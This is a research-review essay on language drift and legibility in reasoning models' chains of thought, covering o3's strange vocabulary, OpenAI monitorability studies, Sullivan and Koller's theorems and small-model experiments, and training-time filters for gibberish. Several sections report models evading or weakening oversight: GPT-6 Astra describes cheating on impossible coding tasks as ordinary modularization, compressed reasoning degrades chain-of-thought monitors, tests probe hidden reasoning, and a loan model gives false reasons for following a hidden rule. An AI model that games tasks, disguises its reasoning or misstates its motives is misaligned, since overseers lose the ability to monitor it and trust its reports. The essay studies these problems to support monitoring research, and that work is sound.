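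OpenAI has not published GPT-5's training data, so the evidence that GPT-5 got "marinade" from o3 is circumstantial. The best argument is that the word seems useless. Two models might both adopt "wait" because it helps them check their work, but it is hard to see why two separate training runs would both settle on "marinade". Scholars who trace the history of manuscripts similarly treat a shared copying error as better evidence of a common source than a shared correct reading, because two scribes are unlikely to make the same arbitrary mistake independently. Even if the two models share a source, it may not be o3's reasoning, since they could have started from related weights.

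In either case, o3 and GPT-5 shouldn't count as two independent examples of RL producing the same strange vocabulary. If the words were new, they first appeared in o3 or an earlier model, so GPT-5 adds little evidence of their novelty.

### What OpenAI measured across the model lifecycle

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) directly examines how model-generated data affects monitorability, along with the effects of pretraining, architecture and RL. Monitorability is how well a monitor can identify aspects of a model's behavior, such as whether it will cause harm. The researchers used two proxies for it. One was how well a model solves problems without writing a chain of thought. The other was controllability, which is how well a model follows instructions about what its chain of thought should look like or contain.

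High scores on either proxy suggest that a model will be harder to monitor. A model that can solve a problem without a chain of thought has less need to write down anything revealing, and one that can control its chain of thought might keep incriminating remarks out of it. The researchers found that models were better at reasoning without a chain of thought when their base models predicted text more accurately, and that some changes to the architecture also improved this ability. RL and model-generated data could both increase controllability. OpenAI calls the proxies imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

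The finding about RL contrasts with a result in OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026. Researchers tested 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks, each of which combined a benchmark problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. The frontier models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. During RL training on mathematics, the compliance score of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model fell by more than a factor of ten.

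Both results can be true. A run that rewards only correct mathematics gives a model no reason to keep following instructions about its wording, while RL on a broader set of tasks might strengthen its ability to follow them. The effect of RL on a chain of thought therefore seems to depend on the run, which is a reason for caution about claims that RL by default makes reasoning strange or leaves it readable.

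The finding about model-generated data fits the idea of inheritance, since it means text written by models can change how a later model handles its chain of thought. But controllability is different from style, because a model that can write in lowercase on request might otherwise write clear prose or cryptic notes. Neither proxy counts odd words, language switches or changes of meaning. To test inherited style directly, researchers could train one copy of a base model on o3's reasoning and another on the same reasoning rewritten in plain English, then give both the same RL and compare their vocabularies.

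### Compressed reasoning in GPT-6 Astra

By September 2026, the reasoning of OpenAI's models was noticeably compressed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes an assessment by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. AISI found that Astra reasons in a more compressed style than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. Its testers could generally understand the raw reasoning, but they found unclear phrases more often than before.

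AISI expects that some of those phrases, such as the ones for levels in OpenAI's classification of cybersecurity requests, would make sense to a reader with the right context. Such terms are ordinary jargon that a reader can look up. AISI does not expect context to explain every phrase, and the rest could be semantic drift, shorthand or mistakes. The assessment was brief and covered only single exchanges, but AISI has some preliminary evidence that Astra reasons less legibly in the later turns of longer tasks, where monitoring may matter most.

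The card also contains a few chains of thought from three generations of models. In one test, the models had to answer a physics question while alternating capital and lowercase letters throughout their reasoning. GPT-5.5 Thinking began, "We need answer multiple choice. Need follow weird instruction", and never complied. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote similar notes and finished with a line of symbols instead of words. Astra wrote a short explanation in alternating case, mostly in complete sentences. All three answered correctly.

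The older models' notes are compressed, dropping words such as "to" and "I", but remain easy to follow. They show that compression began before Astra. The examples are a poor guide to the models' usual style, though, because OpenAI chose them to illustrate how well each model controls its reasoning, and an odd instruction may produce odd notes. Among chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed such instructions 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%.

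Astra may leave out steps because it no longer needs to write them down. AISI estimated that, without a chain of thought, Astra could solve half of the competition mathematics problems that take people about 31 minutes. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 3.6 minutes. AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result. Even a smaller improvement would let the model skip steps that a reader needs, whether or not OpenAI rewarded short reasoning.

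OpenAI's tests found that monitors limited to the chain of thought were less effective on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because Astra's reasoning was shorter, more often empty or nearly empty, and left out evidence the monitor needed. Wording also contributed on one set of impossible coding tasks, where Astra tended to describe its cheating as normal modularization of the code, while GPT-5.6 Sol more openly described bypassing the constraint. Astra's descriptions were less informative, but a test for language mixing or unusual vocabulary would not flag them because they are in standard English.

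Phrases with unclear meanings might also hide reasoning from a monitor. To test this, OpenAI told Astra to secretly solve mathematics problems that take it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens while it worked on a programming task. A monitor that could read everything and was looking for irrelevant mathematics caught the model every time. OpenAI concludes that Astra probably can't conceal complex reasoning in innocent-looking text. The unclear phrases are therefore unlikely to be a code for hiding such reasoning, although some could still have private meanings.

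The trend toward shorter output has continued. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the company's November 2026 models get better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. A model can use fewer tokens by thinking more clearly or by writing in shorthand. Suppose an older model solves a problem in 40 steps of 50 tokens each and a newer one uses half as many tokens. If the newer model takes 20 steps of 50 tokens, it has found a more direct solution, and its reasoning may be easier to follow. If it takes 40 steps of 25 tokens, it has compressed its prose. Researchers could tell these cases apart by counting steps as well as tokens.

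### Training pressure on Claude's reasoning

People who compare reasoning models often describe Claude's chains of thought as readable English. Anthropic's training apparently put pressure on the wording in several ways, so this readability doesn't show that a model can go through a great deal of RL without its prose becoming strange.

Schoen refers to a period before Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 when Anthropic trained on chains of thought directly. While training several recent models, Anthropic also accidentally sent the chain of thought to the RL grader in some percentage of episodes, with no instructions about what to do with it. The grader may still have given higher scores to responses with tidy, friendly reasoning. Even a small percentage can matter, because if the grader received the reasoning in 5% of a million episodes, it would score 50,000 chains of thought.

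Training can also affect a chain of thought that no grader sees. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so rewards for clear, polite answers may spill over into the reasoning. If Anthropic begins a new model's training with reasoning from earlier models, the new model can also inherit their readable style, as GPT-5 may have inherited "marinade". Schoen guesses that every Claude model's chain of thought has effectively had significant training, directly or indirectly.

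OpenAI also reported that it had mistakenly graded chains of thought during RL for models including GPT-5.4 Instant, GPT-5.3 mini and GPT-5.4 mini, though not GPT-5.5. Its analyses found no clear reduction in monitorability, but it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it expects that enough pressure of this kind would damage monitorability. These results offer some reassurance about monitoring but less about style, because a grader could make a model's prose tidier without changing how often a monitor catches misbehavior.

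OpenAI's policy is not to grade chains of thought during RL, which it describes more broadly as a commitment not to put direct optimization pressure on them. Other training can still shape the wording, as o3's safety training seems to have done. Schoen thinks the more assistant-like tone of later GPT-5 models is itself a reason to suspect some pressure on the chain of thought.

nostalgebraist objects that this way of arguing could explain any observation. If strange reasoning counts as evidence that RL causes drift, and readable reasoning counts as a sign that the developer must have intervened, then no model could ever count against the theory. nostalgebraist also regards o3 as the exception, not Claude, since Gemini, Grok, Qwen, Kimi and many other models write reasoning much closer to ordinary English. Schoen replies that outsiders don't know what pressure most of those developers applied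 either.

Another difficulty with attributing Claude's clarity to training on its reasoning is that such training does not always make reasoning clearer. SFT on reasoning seems to have increased o3's repetitive loops, which surprised Schoen. An accidental, uninstructed grader might have had a small effect on Claude, or an unhelpful one.

Schoen's argument is therefore a good reason to exclude Claude as evidence, but not to count it as support for drift, because nobody can say how Claude would write if its training had left the chain of thought alone. R1-Zero is more informative because it had no SFT and DeepSeek described its rewards. Its reasoning was hard to read, but nostalgebraist remembers it as much more legible than o3's.

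### Fable 5's working notes and "Claudish"

Earlier Claude models seemed to avoid even mild compression. Schoen's example is "linter complaining" for "The linter is complaining" (a linter is a program that checks code for likely errors). He would expect such shortcuts from a model trained with a length penalty, though he did not see them in Anthropic's models. But in July 2026, Claude Fable 5 displayed terse, exclamatory working notes.

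It is unclear how typical the notes were. People are more likely to share a strange response than a dull one, so the examples that circulate online don't show how often such notes occur. If one conversation in 1,000 produced them, a million conversations would supply 1,000 examples, enough to make a rare style look universal. The notes may also reflect the style of the summary that Anthropic normally shows in place of the raw reasoning. A useful estimate would need raw chains of thought from randomly chosen prompts, along with those from an earlier Claude model given the same prompts.

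It is also unknown whether Anthropic rewarded brevity. Anthropic describes Fable 5 as more token-efficient than its past models and says that it leads other frontier models on FrontierCode, a test of difficult programming tasks, even at medium effort. A training penalty on long reasoning could explain this, but a more capable model may also use fewer tokens because it makes fewer false starts. The terse wording is slightly better evidence of a penalty, since a model that had only become more direct would not need to drop articles and verbs.

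A length penalty would not explain the exclamations, which add tokens without adding reasoning steps. They look more like the informal language of chats and forum posts, which DeepSeek-V3-Base already produced before any RL. Fable 5 could have learned this tone from chats and forum posts or from an earlier model's reasoning. In either case, the style would not have to originate in RL.

Users have also complained of a clipped style in Claude's visible answers, which some call "Claudish". The style of the answers could be related to that of the reasoning, because a habit that training strengthens in the reasoning can carry over into the answers, and vice versa. But developers also train answers on people's preferences, so the clipped answers may have a separate cause. If the habits are linked, features such as missing articles and sentence fragments should become more common in both the reasoning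 and the answers at about the same point in training. Anthropic could check this with its training checkpoints, but users can compare only the finished models.

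## Small models trained to expose the cause of drift

Researchers who train small models can start several runs from the same base model, change the training method and compare the prose. Sullivan and Koller trained 30 small models, each with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, to find out when language drift occurs. They also proved three theorems about how far training could move a model away from human language. The theorems don't answer most practical questions, but the training runs suggest that drift occurs when RL has to teach a model something its base model can't already do.

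### Drift between communicating agents

Researchers saw language drift years before reasoning models existed, in neural networks that had to exchange messages to complete a task. Mordatch and Abbeel (2017), in *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, gave untrained agents up to 20 symbols with no assigned meanings and rewarded them for reaching shared goals. The agents learned to use separate symbols for places, actions and other agents, and to combine them. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (2017), by contrast, one pair of agents got every training case right but only 25.6% of new ones, because their code had no reusable parts.

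Unlike those agents, the ones in *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) learned from human language before RL. The researchers first trained them to imitate 5,808 human negotiations over books, hats and balls, then used RL to make them better negotiators. When both agents learned at once, their messages diverged from human language. The researchers therefore kept one agent fixed and added an update on human dialogues after every four RL updates.

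Lee, Cho and Kiela measured the drift in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019). One network translated French into English, and a second translated that English into German. The reward depended only on the German. RL raised the German's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 16.3 to 24.5, while the English score fell from 27.2 to 12.4. The first network also tended to repeat the same token, since nothing encouraged it to end its message.

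A network can also drift while writing fluent English. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, trained one agent to describe a picture so that another could pick it out from a pair. One speaker used "tree" for the ground, which is semantic drift. Another wrote that Mike had a hat, which was true of both pictures, yet its partner chose correctly. The message apparently had some extra meaning for the two agents that a person couldn't see. On the harder pairs, agents that learned without any English succeeded 98% of the time with each other, while people who read their messages did no better than chance.

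A reasoning model both writes and reads its chain of thought, so writer and reader always change together, as they did in the negotiation runs that diverged. But a reasoning model starts with far more knowledge of human language than the negotiation agents had, and it is uncertain how much this protects it from drift.

### A formal definition

In Sullivan and Koller's definition of drift, *x* is a prompt, *z* a chain of thought and *y* an answer. *P<sub>H</sub>* gives the probability that a person would write each combination of *z* and *y*, and π gives the model's probability. The language drift of the model is

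$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_{z,y} P_H(z,y\mid x)\,\ln\frac{P_H(z,y\mid x)}{\pi(z,y\mid x)}\right]$$

This is the KL divergence from human language to the model, averaged over the prompts people write. It is zero when the two match and large when the model rarely writes what people often write.

Suppose there is one prompt and two possible chains of thought, a standard one that people use 90% of the time and an odd one that they use 10% of the time. Both lead to the right answer. If a model uses the standard one only 1% of the time, its drift is

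$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.01} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.99} \approx 4.05 - 0.23 = 3.82$$

Drift is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. The model still answers correctly every time, so a reward for correct answers would not discourage the change. If the standard version became another ten times rarer, drift would rise to 5.89 nats without lowering the reward.

Drift in this sense differs from poor legibility. A model that wrote gibberish half the time and otherwise wrote exactly as people do would have drifted by only ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. Readers might well prefer a model that always used the standard chain of thought, but its drift would be infinite because it would never write the odd version that people sometimes use.

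The definition also makes it hard to say whether language mixing is drift, because the answer depends on how often people would mix languages in response to the same prompt. Sullivan and Koller doubt that language mixing should count as drift, so their results are at best indirect evidence about R1-Zero's mixture of English and Chinese.

### Why RLVR sets no limit

The first theorem concerns any sequence of models in which RLVR never reduces the expected reward. The drift of such a sequence has no upper bound:

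$$\sup_{\text{RLVR}} \mathrm{LD}(\pi_n) = \infty$$

To prove this, Sullivan and Koller imagine a model that always gives the best answer but writes the chain of thought that people would be least likely to write. They mix it with the starting model in ever larger proportions. The reward can't fall, because the added model always answers correctly. When the added model makes up 99% of the mixture, ordinary text has a hundredth of its original probability, which adds about 4.6 nats of drift. At 99.9999%, the increase is about 13.8 nats, and it grows without limit as the added model's share approaches 100%.

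The proof constructs these models directly and doesn't follow the updates that an algorithm such as GRPO would make, so it gives no reason to expect a real training run to move toward such models.

### Why SFT's limit offers little protection

The second theorem gives SFT a finite bound, γ, provided that the model's average error in predicting the training data never rises:

$$\sup_{\text{SFT}} \mathrm{LD}(\pi_n) \leq \gamma < \infty$$

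The error equals the data's unpredictability, which is fixed, plus the KL divergence from the data to the model. If the error never rises, neither does the average divergence, so the model stays within a fixed distance of the data. The data are also a finite distance from human language, so the two distances together limit how far the model can drift.

The limit can be very loose. If the SFT data for the two-trace example use the odd version 99% of the time and the model starts out writing as people do, the limit in the proof is about 294 nats. But a model that learned the data perfectly would drift by only 3.82 nats, the same amount as the RLVR model in the earlier example.

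The theorem also assumes that the training data give every possible response some probability. No finite set of examples does this, so the theorem applies to an idealized source of examples and not to the files that developers train on. If all the examples used the standard chain of thought, a model that memorized them would use the odd one less and less, and its drift would grow without limit even as its error fell.

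Supervised training can teach a model to write nonsense. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained 124-million-parameter models from scratch on artificial word problems whose solutions a program can check step by step. A model trained on solutions with 10% shuffling answered 60.1% of the hardest problems correctly, compared with 58.0% for a model trained on clean solutions. None of the first model's written solutions passed the checks. With 30% shuffling, accuracy on the hardest problems fell to 27.8%, so the order of the text did matter at that level.

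### Whether readable prose must cost accuracy

The third theorem seems the most troubling for anyone who wants readable reasoning. It shows that for any finite limit ε on drift, there is a higher finite limit δ that allows a greater expected reward *R*:

$$\max_{\mathrm{LD}(\pi)\leq\delta} R(\pi) \;>\; \max_{\mathrm{LD}(\pi)\leq\varepsilon} R(\pi)$$

The proof starts from a model that always gives the best answer. People sometimes give other answers, to which this model assigns zero probability, so its drift is infinite and exceeds any finite limit. Mixing a little of this model into the best model within the limit raises the reward and keeps the drift finite. The mixture's drift must still exceed the limit, because no model within the limit can have a higher reward than the best one.

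The argument depends entirely on the answers. Suppose that people answer a question correctly 90% of the time, and that a model learns to answer more accurately without changing how it writes. By the formal definition, it still drifts:

| Correct answers (%) | Drift with unchanged prose (nats) |
|---:|---:|
| 90 | 0 |
| 99 | 0.14 |
| 99.9 | 0.37 |
| 99.99 | 0.60 |
| 100 | infinite |

The theorem would fail if the definition covered only the chain of thought. A model could then write exactly the reasoning that people write, always give the right answer, and earn the maximum reward with no drift. This is possible in the formal setting because an answer doesn't have to follow from the reasoning before it. A real model usually needs its reasoning to reach the answer, so only experiments can show whether readable prose reduces accuracy.

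Sullivan and Koller nevertheless conclude that developers must accept increasing drift if they want RLVR to keep improving the most capable models. They have not yet tested the third theorem experimentally, though they cite the small drop in coding scores caused by R1's language reward as support.

The translation experiment gives some evidence in the other direction. Lee and colleagues added one reward for plausible English and another for English that matched a picture of the scene. In one version, the English score recovered from 12.4 to 26.2, and the German score rose from 24.5 to 27.9. When the French-to-English network was frozen so that its English could not drift, training the other network still brought the German score to 22.4, so most of the original gain didn't require drift.

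Lu, Singhal and colleagues also improved both language and task performance in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020), without a reward for natural English. They briefly trained a copy of an agent on the task, had the original imitate the copy's messages for a limited number of steps, and repeated the process. Brief imitation seems to pass on regular patterns more easily than quirks. These results don't contradict the theorem, which is about the best possible model. They show that a constraint on language can help a model that is still far from perfect.

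### When RL stays close to the base model

Several studies found that RL changes a model less than SFT does, which seems to conflict with the idea that RLVR is the main source of drift. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with SFT in some runs and GRPO without a KL penalty in others. For the same improvement on the new task, RL changed the model less and damaged its other abilities less. They measured the change with the same kind of KL divergence that Sullivan and Koller use, but compared the trained model with the original model instead of with people.

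Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation is that RL learns from responses the model itself wrote, so it mostly reweights existing behavior, while SFT can pull a model toward any examples the developer chooses. The examples seem to matter more than the algorithm, because in a simplified task with images of digits, SFT did better than RL when the researchers chose the correct labels closest to the original model's predictions.

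*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) reports a similar contrast for Qwen3-14B-Base, whose output drifted substantially under SFT but much less under RL. According to *Sparse but Critical*, RLVR makes large changes to only a small fraction of a model's next-token predictions. Those few changes could still alter the style conspicuously. If training raises the probability of a Chinese word at one point in an English solution, the rest of the sentence may follow in Chinese without any further change to the model.

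The pass@*k* study *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue et al., 2025) gives another reason to expect little drift. It also found that base models could already produce the reasoning of their RL-trained versions. If RL only selects from existing solutions, it will probably keep their wording too.

Sullivan and Koller accept this for tasks that a base model can already do. They argue that drift comes from tasks it can't do, where RL has to produce new behavior. Because the reward doesn't depend on the wording, new ways of writing can arise alongside new ways of solving problems. If they are right, the same algorithm will cause drift in one model and not in another, depending on what each could do at the start.

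### RLVR and SFT on the same problems

To test this, Sullivan and Koller trained the base versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K, a set of grade school word problems. Large models solve these easily, but two of the three small models could barely solve any, so GSM8K could stand in for a very hard dataset. It also includes written solutions, which SFT needs. For RLVR, the researchers used DAPO, a variant of GRPO. They found the best settings for each model and method, then trained each combination with five random seeds.

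Each prompt contained two solved examples. The base models copied the format, but after answering they kept writing and answering new questions until they reached the limit of 256 tokens. The reward counted only the last answer, so a model could solve the problem and get no credit.

Sullivan and Koller therefore counted both correct final answers and correct answers followed by more questions as successes for the base models. The sum estimates how often a model could already solve the problem.

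| Model | Base, correct but kept going (%) | Base, correct final answer (%) | After RLVR (%) | After SFT (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama | 6 | 2 | 23 | 32 |
| Gemma | 2 | 1 | 12 | 24 |
| Qwen | 41 | 20 | 79 | 63 |

Qwen could already solve about 61% of the problems before RLVR. Training raised its score by 59 points, and it could have gained 41 of those points just by learning to stop. Llama's combined accuracy nearly tripled, from 8% to 23%, and Gemma's rose from 3% to 12%, so these two models seem to have learned more about solving the problems from RLVR.

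Nobody can sample from the full distribution of human language, so Sullivan and Koller measured legibility instead of drift. They cut each chain of thought at ten points, from 0% to 90% of the way through. Three small instruction-tuned models, with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, then predicted the trained model's answer, whether or not it was right. They were not given the question, so they had to rely on the reasoning.

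The next table summarizes the difference between RLVR and SFT over all ten cuts. A negative number means the RLVR reasoning was harder to follow. The numbers are areas under a curve, not percentages, so mainly their signs and relative sizes matter. For the rows marked "similar accuracy", the researchers used an earlier checkpoint of whichever method had done better.

| Readers and checkpoints | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
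|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Instruction-tuned models, best checkpoints | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
| Instruction-tuned models, similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | 0.01 |
| Other runs of the same kind, best checkpoints | −0.17 | −0.09 | 0.56 |
| Other runs of the same kind, similar accuracy | −0.15 | −0.14 | 0.39 |

RLVR made reasoning less legible than SFT did in Llama and Gemma but not in Qwen, as the hypothesis predicts. Matching the checkpoints by accuracy hardly changed this, so accuracy alone doesn't explain the difference.

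Sullivan and Koller also checked that the models were using their reasoning. When they replaced a chain of thought with one of similar length from another problem, the model became much less likely to give its original answer. In most cases, its confidence in that answer also grew as it read more of its own reasoning. The accuracy-matched SFT version of Gemma was an exception, which makes the comparison with it less reliable.

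### Other explanations for the difference

Besides its ability to solve these problems, Qwen differs from the other two models in its pretraining data, and its base model may already have written in a style that the readers found easy to follow. With only three models, any such difference could explain the result just as well as the novelty of the task does.

Gemma doesn't fit the simplest version of the hypothesis. Its base model was the worst at the task, so the task was most novel to it, yet its legibility gap was smaller than Llama's. Sullivan and Koller suggest that the task was too hard for Gemma to receive many useful updates. A rough calculation supports them. If Gemma had a 1% chance of earning the reward on each attempt, about 53% of groups of 64 attempts would contain no success and so provide no learning signal for GRPO. For Llama, at 2%, it would be about 27%. On this account,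 drift is greatest when the base model usually fails at a task but occasionally succeeds by luck.

A better test would keep the model fixed and vary the difficulty. Park and colleagues came close when they added harder problems to Qwen's training in Korean, which moved its reasoning largely to English. Difficulty clearly mattered, but Qwen already knew English well, so harder training problems can also amplify an existing habit.

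The gap may also exist because SFT made the models' reasoning more legible, by training them to imitate clear solutions to the same kind of problem, while RLVR left it much as it was. Sullivan and Koller didn't report legibility scores for the untrained base models, so the result shows that the two methods led to different prose, but not that RLVR moved Llama or Gemma further from human language.

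The paper's examples of prose from RLVR are mild compared with the GPT-5 excerpts it quotes. A person can follow both the Llama and the Gemma examples. Llama became wordy and repeated phrases from the question. In a problem where Siobhan has two fewer jewels than Aaron, who has 25, it wrote "2 - 25 = 23". This follows the word order of "2 fewer than 25" and is correct if the minus sign is read as "fewer than". Gemma wrote "Chicken sausages are 38" twice in a row before solving a problem correctly.

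### Whether separate runs drift the same way

Sullivan and Koller tested whether RLVR pushes a model toward the same new style in every run. They had the other four runs of the same model and method guess the answers from each run's reasoning, which should be easy if the runs share a style. For Llama and Gemma, RLVR runs were worse at this than SFT runs. They conclude that each RLVR run drifted in its own direction, and that even a model trained on the same data might be a poor monitor of another's reasoning.

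The SFT runs were all trained on the same written solutions, which would make their reasoning easy for one another to interpret even if the RLVR runs hadn't diverged much. An RLVR run might also just be worse at predicting answers from reasoning. Researchers could separate these explanations by also testing each run on its own reasoning. If a run predicted its own answers far better than those of the other runs, it would probably have developed its own style. If it did badly on both, it would just be poor at the task.

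For Qwen, the RLVR runs understood each other much better than the SFT runs did. This may be because the RLVR runs stayed close to a shared base model, but they were also better at mathematics, and the gap shrank from 0.56 to 0.39 when the researchers matched accuracy.

### How far the result may extend

Using small models as readers is probably not the most serious limitation. Roytburg and colleagues, whose partial-reasoning test Sullivan and Koller adapted, found that their legibility rankings barely depended on which small model was the reader, and a 7-billion-parameter reader gave similar rankings. But they compared 12 quite different models, and the choice of reader could matter more when the differences are subtle. Sullivan and Koller also didn't test human readers.

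The score also depends on where a calculation appears in the text. A solution that works out the answer halfway through gives readers more chances to guess it than one that does so in the last line, even if both are equally clear.

A single dataset of short arithmetic problems is a weak basis for predictions about models that reason for thousands of tokens. Other training data may have the opposite effect. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* reports that the early stages of RLVR can make reasoning a better guide to what a model is doing, but that this depends strongly on the training data, including how diverse they are and whether they contain instruction-following tasks.

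The experiment also doesn't show whether RL created the new habits or amplified old ones. Llama may have learned to solve more problems while writing in a way its base model already did occasionally. All three base models are public, so researchers could check how often they write a subtraction backwards or repeat a sentence.

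## Competing explanations and what each predicts

Sullivan and Koller's experiments suggest when drift is likely, but not why o3 came to use words such as "marinade" or whether those words helped it. In October 2025, 1a3orn proposed six possible causes: a more efficient language, accidental by-products of training, filler that helps a model leave an unproductive line of reasoning, deliberate concealment, undirected drift, and conflict between learned habits. Several could apply to the same model. For example, an odd word might start as an accident, turn out to help, and eventually acquire a meaning.

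### A more efficient language

RL would favor a private vocabulary if it let a model solve more problems. The change could begin with one word in a slightly unusual sense, as with "watchers", or with switches between two languages that become so frequent that the languages merge. If the odd words do real work, deleting them should greatly reduce accuracy. 1a3orn also expects their frequencies to follow the Zipf–Mandelbrot law, as words in human languages do:

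$$f(r) \propto \frac{1}{(r+b)^a}$$

*f(r)* is the frequency of the *r*-th most common word, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the text. This would be a weak test, because even the "words" produced by typing letters and spaces at random roughly follow such a law.

Models can use text that people can't read. Sullivan and Koller cite a 2026 study by Zhu and colleagues that compressed text into a form illegible to people without making it much harder for language models to use. The method used only prompts, so the models already had this ability.

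There is much less evidence that RL has pushed reasoning toward such a code. Jose's experiment with cutting off illegible reasoning is weak support, especially since much of R1's nonsense seems to have come from a faulty server. The explanation is more plausible for a few of o3's terms, such as "aggregator", because a model that often reasons about hidden graders could benefit from having one word for them. A phrase like "disclaim disclaim illusions" doesn't obviously make reasoning more efficient.

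### By-products of credit assignment

GRPO rewards or penalizes a response as a whole, so it can reinforce text that did not contribute to the reward. 1a3orn calls such text a spandrel, biologists' term for a trait that evolved as a side effect of something else.

Suppose a model works out the key step of a proof, then repeats a word a few times before finishing. The key step makes the answer correct, but if such repetition tends to follow key steps, it will also be more common in correct responses than in wrong ones. Training then makes both more likely, although only the key step was useful.

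If the odd tokens are spandrels, deleting them should reduce accuracy little or not at all. Jose, commenting on 1a3orn's typology, favored a version of this explanation in which the tokens still help slightly, perhaps because each one gives the model another round of computation. He noted that deleting them also forces the model to continue from text unlike what it normally writes. A small loss of accuracy would therefore be consistent with the tokens helping slightly or not at all.

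*CWM* (2025), Meta's report on training its open-weight programming model Code World Model, describes a case of this kind of reinforcement. Gibberish usually led to lower rewards, so it became rarer at the start of RL. Later it could become more common again, because some responses containing gibberish succeeded and training reinforced them. This happened especially in software engineering tasks, where the model edits files and runs commands over many turns.

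Meta does not explain the reversal further, but selection could produce it. Suppose that 8 of 16 attempts at a task succeed. Early in training, gibberish appears in one success and four failures, so GRPO makes it less likely. Training gradually removes the kinds of gibberish that cause failures, leaving mostly harmless ones. If these appear in two successes and one failure, GRPO makes them more likely, even if they did not help.

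Long tasks make such accidents easier to reinforce. Code World Model could use up to about 131,000 tokens on a software task and received a single reward at the end. In the longest responses, 100 tokens of gibberish would make up less than 0.1% of the text but would get the same advantage as the code that fixed the bug.

Meta's countermeasure was to reject any response containing even one token that was both rare and very improbable in context. The token's number in the vocabulary had to be above 100,000, since higher numbers generally mean rarer tokens, and its probability *p* had to satisfy

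$$\ln p < -\ln(128{,}256) - 2$$

The vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so the limit is about one in 950,000, roughly a seventh of the probability each token would have if all tokens were equally likely. Meta says this filter stopped the increase and worked better than filters based on probability and position alone.

The filter may have been especially good at catching stray foreign words. Code World Model's vocabulary is the same size as Llama 3's, which Meta made by adding about 28,000 tokens, mainly for languages other than English, to an existing set of 100,000. If the two vocabularies are the same, most tokens numbered above 100,000 come from that addition. But the filter would miss a foreign word to which the model had learned to assign a high probability, and it would miss "scoreboard" used as a name for a hidden grader. It would also miss most of a repetitive loop, because each repetition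 makes the next one more probable.

*CWM* describes two other ways Meta dealt with credit assignment. Meta removed math problems that an earlier version of the model always solved without reasoning, partly to avoid reinforcing bad reasoning that happened to precede a memorized answer. RL also did not stop the model from making mistakes when editing files, so Meta used successful responses without tool errors for SFT before another round of RL.

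Other developers have added similar safeguards. *T1* (2025) gave a reward of −1 to responses that were repetitive, too long, garbled or in mixed languages, which its developers say kept training from collapsing. The model sometimes wrote fluent text that made little sense, so they also filtered out text with unusual perplexity. *MiroMind-M1* (2025) warns that omitting the KL penalty, as is often done to encourage long reasoning, can let a model move far from its starting point. Its developers penalized repetition more heavily the earlier it began and found that this made training more stable.

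### Vestigial reasoning

Caleb Biddulph makes a related argument in *Vestigial reasoning in RL* (2025), that much of a chain of thought may be left over from earlier training and no longer have a function. Unlike a spandrel, which may never have been useful, vestigial reasoning may once have helped the model find the answer. Biddulph suggests asking why a passage was associated with high reward during training, instead of assuming that it must help now.

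His main example is a model that Andy Arditi and colleagues trained to approve or reject loan applications. The reward followed a hidden rule, such as approving only Canadian applicants. The model learned the rule but often gave other reasons for its decisions. Arditi then made it answer immediately, without reasoning:

| Condition | Decisions that followed the hidden rule (%) |
|---|---:|
| Normal reasoning | 99.5 |
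| No reasoning, original prompt | 73.6 |
| No reasoning, prompt changed to ask only for a decision | 81.3 |

Biddulph's conclusion that the reasoning was vestigial is too strong. If guessing would follow the rule half the time, the model lost between 37% and 52% of its advantage over guessing. Biddulph attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format, which may explain some of it, but the model may also have needed its reasoning for some applications.

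A second result from the same project is better evidence for his account. The researchers tried many hidden rules and checked whether, before RL, relying on the relevant fact tended to produce the rewarded decision. RL usually made the model mention the fact more often if relying on it had tended to produce the rewarded decision, and less often if it had tended to produce the wrong one.

For example, before RL, a model that discusses an applicant's income will usually favor applicants with money left over each month. This habit helps if the hidden rule is to approve those applicants and hurts if the rule is to approve only applicants who are losing money. In the second case, RL favors reasoning that ignores or plays down income, whether or not that reasoning leads to the decision. The model's initial habits therefore strongly affect what it writes later, as the amplification view predicts.

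### Filler, concealment, drift and conflict

Nonsense might also help a model without expressing any thought. 1a3orn compares this to taking a walk when stuck on a problem. A model can't pause its writing, but a long stretch of filler could push an unproductive line of reasoning further back in the context and make a fresh approach more likely. In one example, o3 repeated "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" more than ten times, wrote "Ok I'm going insane", and then returned to the question.

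If models write nonsense to interrupt themselves when solving hard problems, it should come in large blocks, and models with tools should produce less of it because they have other ways to interrupt themselves. *CWM* reports that gibberish grew especially in tasks with tools, which is evidence against the second prediction, though these tasks were also long. The o3 checkpoints also count against this explanation, because loops became much more common after safety training, whereas a habit that helps solve hard problems should have spread during capability training.

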